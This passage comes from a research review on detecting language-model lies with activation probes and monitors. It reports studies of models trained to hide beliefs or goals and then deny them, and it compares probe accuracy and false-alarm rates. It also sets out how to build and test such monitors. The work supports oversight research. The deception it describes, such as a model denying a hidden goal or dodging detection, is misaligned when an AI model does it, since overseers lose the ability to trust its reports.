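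Lies that come from training seem harder to detect than lies that follow from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One used feminine word endings when it translated a female user's sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief.

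Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.50. On this measure, two activation probes fell from 0.85 and 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.52 and 0.65 on trained ones. Their AUROC fell less, to 0.75 for both, so badly placed thresholds probably caused part of the drop. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had selected lies visible in the reasoning.

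The most encouraging result so far is from Hollinsworth and colleagues (October 2026). They trained several types of probe on 163,016 conversations they had gathered from 28 sources, the largest collection of its kind. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the text didn't show which model was lying. Their most complex probe, a small neural network that combines many layers and tokens, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

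Most of the training conversations contained lies that contradicted something earlier in the text, so the probe had generalised to a very different sort of lie. This weakens the case that probes can't generalise in this way, although the earlier failures mostly involved simpler probes and much narrower data. The remaining errors would still matter in practice. If 1 per cent of denials were lies, a probe that caught 94 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest denials would raise about three false alarms for every lie it caught.

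### Training and testing a monitor

A monitor's training data should include all three kinds of truth, with several reasons for lying within each. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on one set of lies, it averaged 0.73 on the others. When they trained it on five sets and tested it on the sixth, the average rose to 0.85.

But mixing more types of lie isn't always enough. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) added inventions, omissions and exaggerations to a probe's training data, both separately and together. The mixture wasn't the best choice on any of their four tests. However, each experiment added 1,000 examples, so the mixture probably had fewer of each type, and all the added examples came from one source. Al Zami and colleagues also found no benefit from using more varied questions to build a detector from role-play.

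What seems to matter is whether the examples separate lying from whatever usually accompanies it. The added questions in the probe by von Klinski and colleagues did this for obedience. Hollinsworth and colleagues did it for the words "Yes" and "No", by following both honest and dishonest answers with both honest and dishonest replies to a question about them. For the three kinds of truth, a developer could take definitions, facts and inferences that the model handles correctly and collect honest and dishonest answers to each in four settings:

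- an ordinary question
- a user who is mistaken
- an instruction to lie
- a role that calls for false answers.

Within each combination, negative words and agreement with the user should be equally common in honest and dishonest answers.

Another option is to use a separate monitor for each type of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, and in real use nobody would know in advance which type of lie to expect. Dividing monitors by kind of truth may work better, since the text often shows whether a statement is a definition or an inference but rarely shows why a model might lie. It would be simpler to run all three monitors on every statement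 and flag it if any of them raised an alarm, but this could triple the false alarms.

Developers should also report results for each kind separately, because an average can hide failures. The layer-40 probe on Llama averaged 0.78 over five sets of lies, even though it ranked the insider-trading answers backwards. Liars' Bench sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by whether they concern the world or the model itself. None of these studies reports separate results for lies about definitions, facts and logic, so we don't know whether current monitors miss more of one kind than another.

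A developer also needs to check the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of statement, on honest statements not used to set the threshold. This takes more data than measuring AUROC. With 600 true statements of one kind, about as many as Ying and colleagues have, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means six alarms, and the real rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 2.2 per cent. A developer who wants to promise one false alarm in a thousand would need many thousands of honest statements of each kind.

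Finally, the test answers should come from the model that the monitor will watch, because only its own answers show how it behaves when it misleads someone. A false sentence that researchers insert as the model's reply may activate a truth probe, but the model didn't generate it. Training on the model's own answers can also help. Al Zami and colleagues trained one probe on ready-made statements with honest and dishonest instructions, and another on about 3,300 answers that Llama wrote. The second averaged 0.88 on the benchmark's five sets, compared with 0.78 for the first. Such answers may not be essential for training, though, since Hollinsworth and colleagues succeeded with conversations that came almost entirely from other sources.
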